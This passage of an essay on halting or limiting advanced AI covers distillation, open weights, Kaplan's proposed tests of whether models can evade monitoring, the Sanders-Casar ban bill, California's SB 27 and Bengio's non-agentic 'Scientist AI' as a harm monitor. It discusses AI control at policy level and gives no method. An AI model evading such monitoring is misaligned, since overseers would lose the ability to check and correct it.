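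Copying weakens the limits further. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which can take far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Developers also publish some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anybody can then download and modify them, and no treaty could recall every copy. Scher and colleagues give two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as examples of models only slightly above their limit, at about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

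Copying mostly spreads abilities that already exist, though. If the leading companies stopped, their imitators would have no better models to copy. A halt would therefore work best if it began before anyone published or leaked a model that could automate AI research. After such a release, many more groups could continue the work themselves.

Other ways of setting limits have weaknesses too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies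 to do more reinforcement learning, which may make alignment harder. Kaplan would combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company. These measures track the danger more closely than computing power does, but foreign governments can't check them by satellite.

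The weakness of computing limits is a particular problem for Yampolskiy. His ban, like the safeguards he rejects, would have to work forever, even as the technology it forbids became cheaper. He can fairly reply that a broken ban is easier to repair than a broken safeguard, since people who discover a forbidden project may still have time to stop it. MIRI's halt needs to last only until researchers learn to build the technology safely, though that could take decades.

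### Politics at the end of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty". The bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

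Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had support from several employees of leading AI companies, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

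The Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI didn't seem to decide many votes, so the result isn't a mandate for a ban. Polls measure support more directly. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though it is easier to agree with that than to accept the burdens of enforcing it.

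Opponents of a ban mostly cite competition. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to an American ban without a treaty, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that binds China and lets each side check that the other is complying. Sanders and Casar's bill also defines superintelligence so broadly that a court might decide some existing systems already qualify.

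Politicians can also slow AI development without banning it. A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for advanced AI research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill covers companies that spend over $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, say they think it could slow AI development meaningfully. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, but now thought the risk of doing nothing was greater.

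OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a leading company can stop some of its work for a week or two under pressure. They are weak evidence that an industry could stop for decades, but they count against the idea that competing companies can never slow down.

### Narrow and non-agentic systems

A ban would be easier to accept if people could get most of AI's benefits without superintelligence. Yampolskiy expects that they could, using narrow systems such as protein-folding models. Katzke and Futerman also think several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of one general system.

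The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building AI that is general but has no goals. Their "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but wouldn't act in the world. It could help researchers, and it could also estimate the chance that another system's planned action would cause harm and block the action if that chance were too high.

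The main practical objection to Bengio's proposal is that agents are more useful. A company that wants software written would rather have a system that writes, tests and corrects it than one that only answers questions about it. A question-answering system is also easy to turn into an agent by running it in a loop and carrying out its answers. So developers might learn from the proposal how to build something safer, but somebody would still have to stop others from adding the loop.

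Narrow systems can also be dangerous. A tool that designs proteins could help someone design a toxin, and a system that only does AI research could begin the recursive self-improvement that Yampolskiy fears. Regulators would have to judge which narrow abilities to allow. They could at least inspect the training data, because a system that only predicts how proteins fold can be trained on protein data instead of the whole internet.
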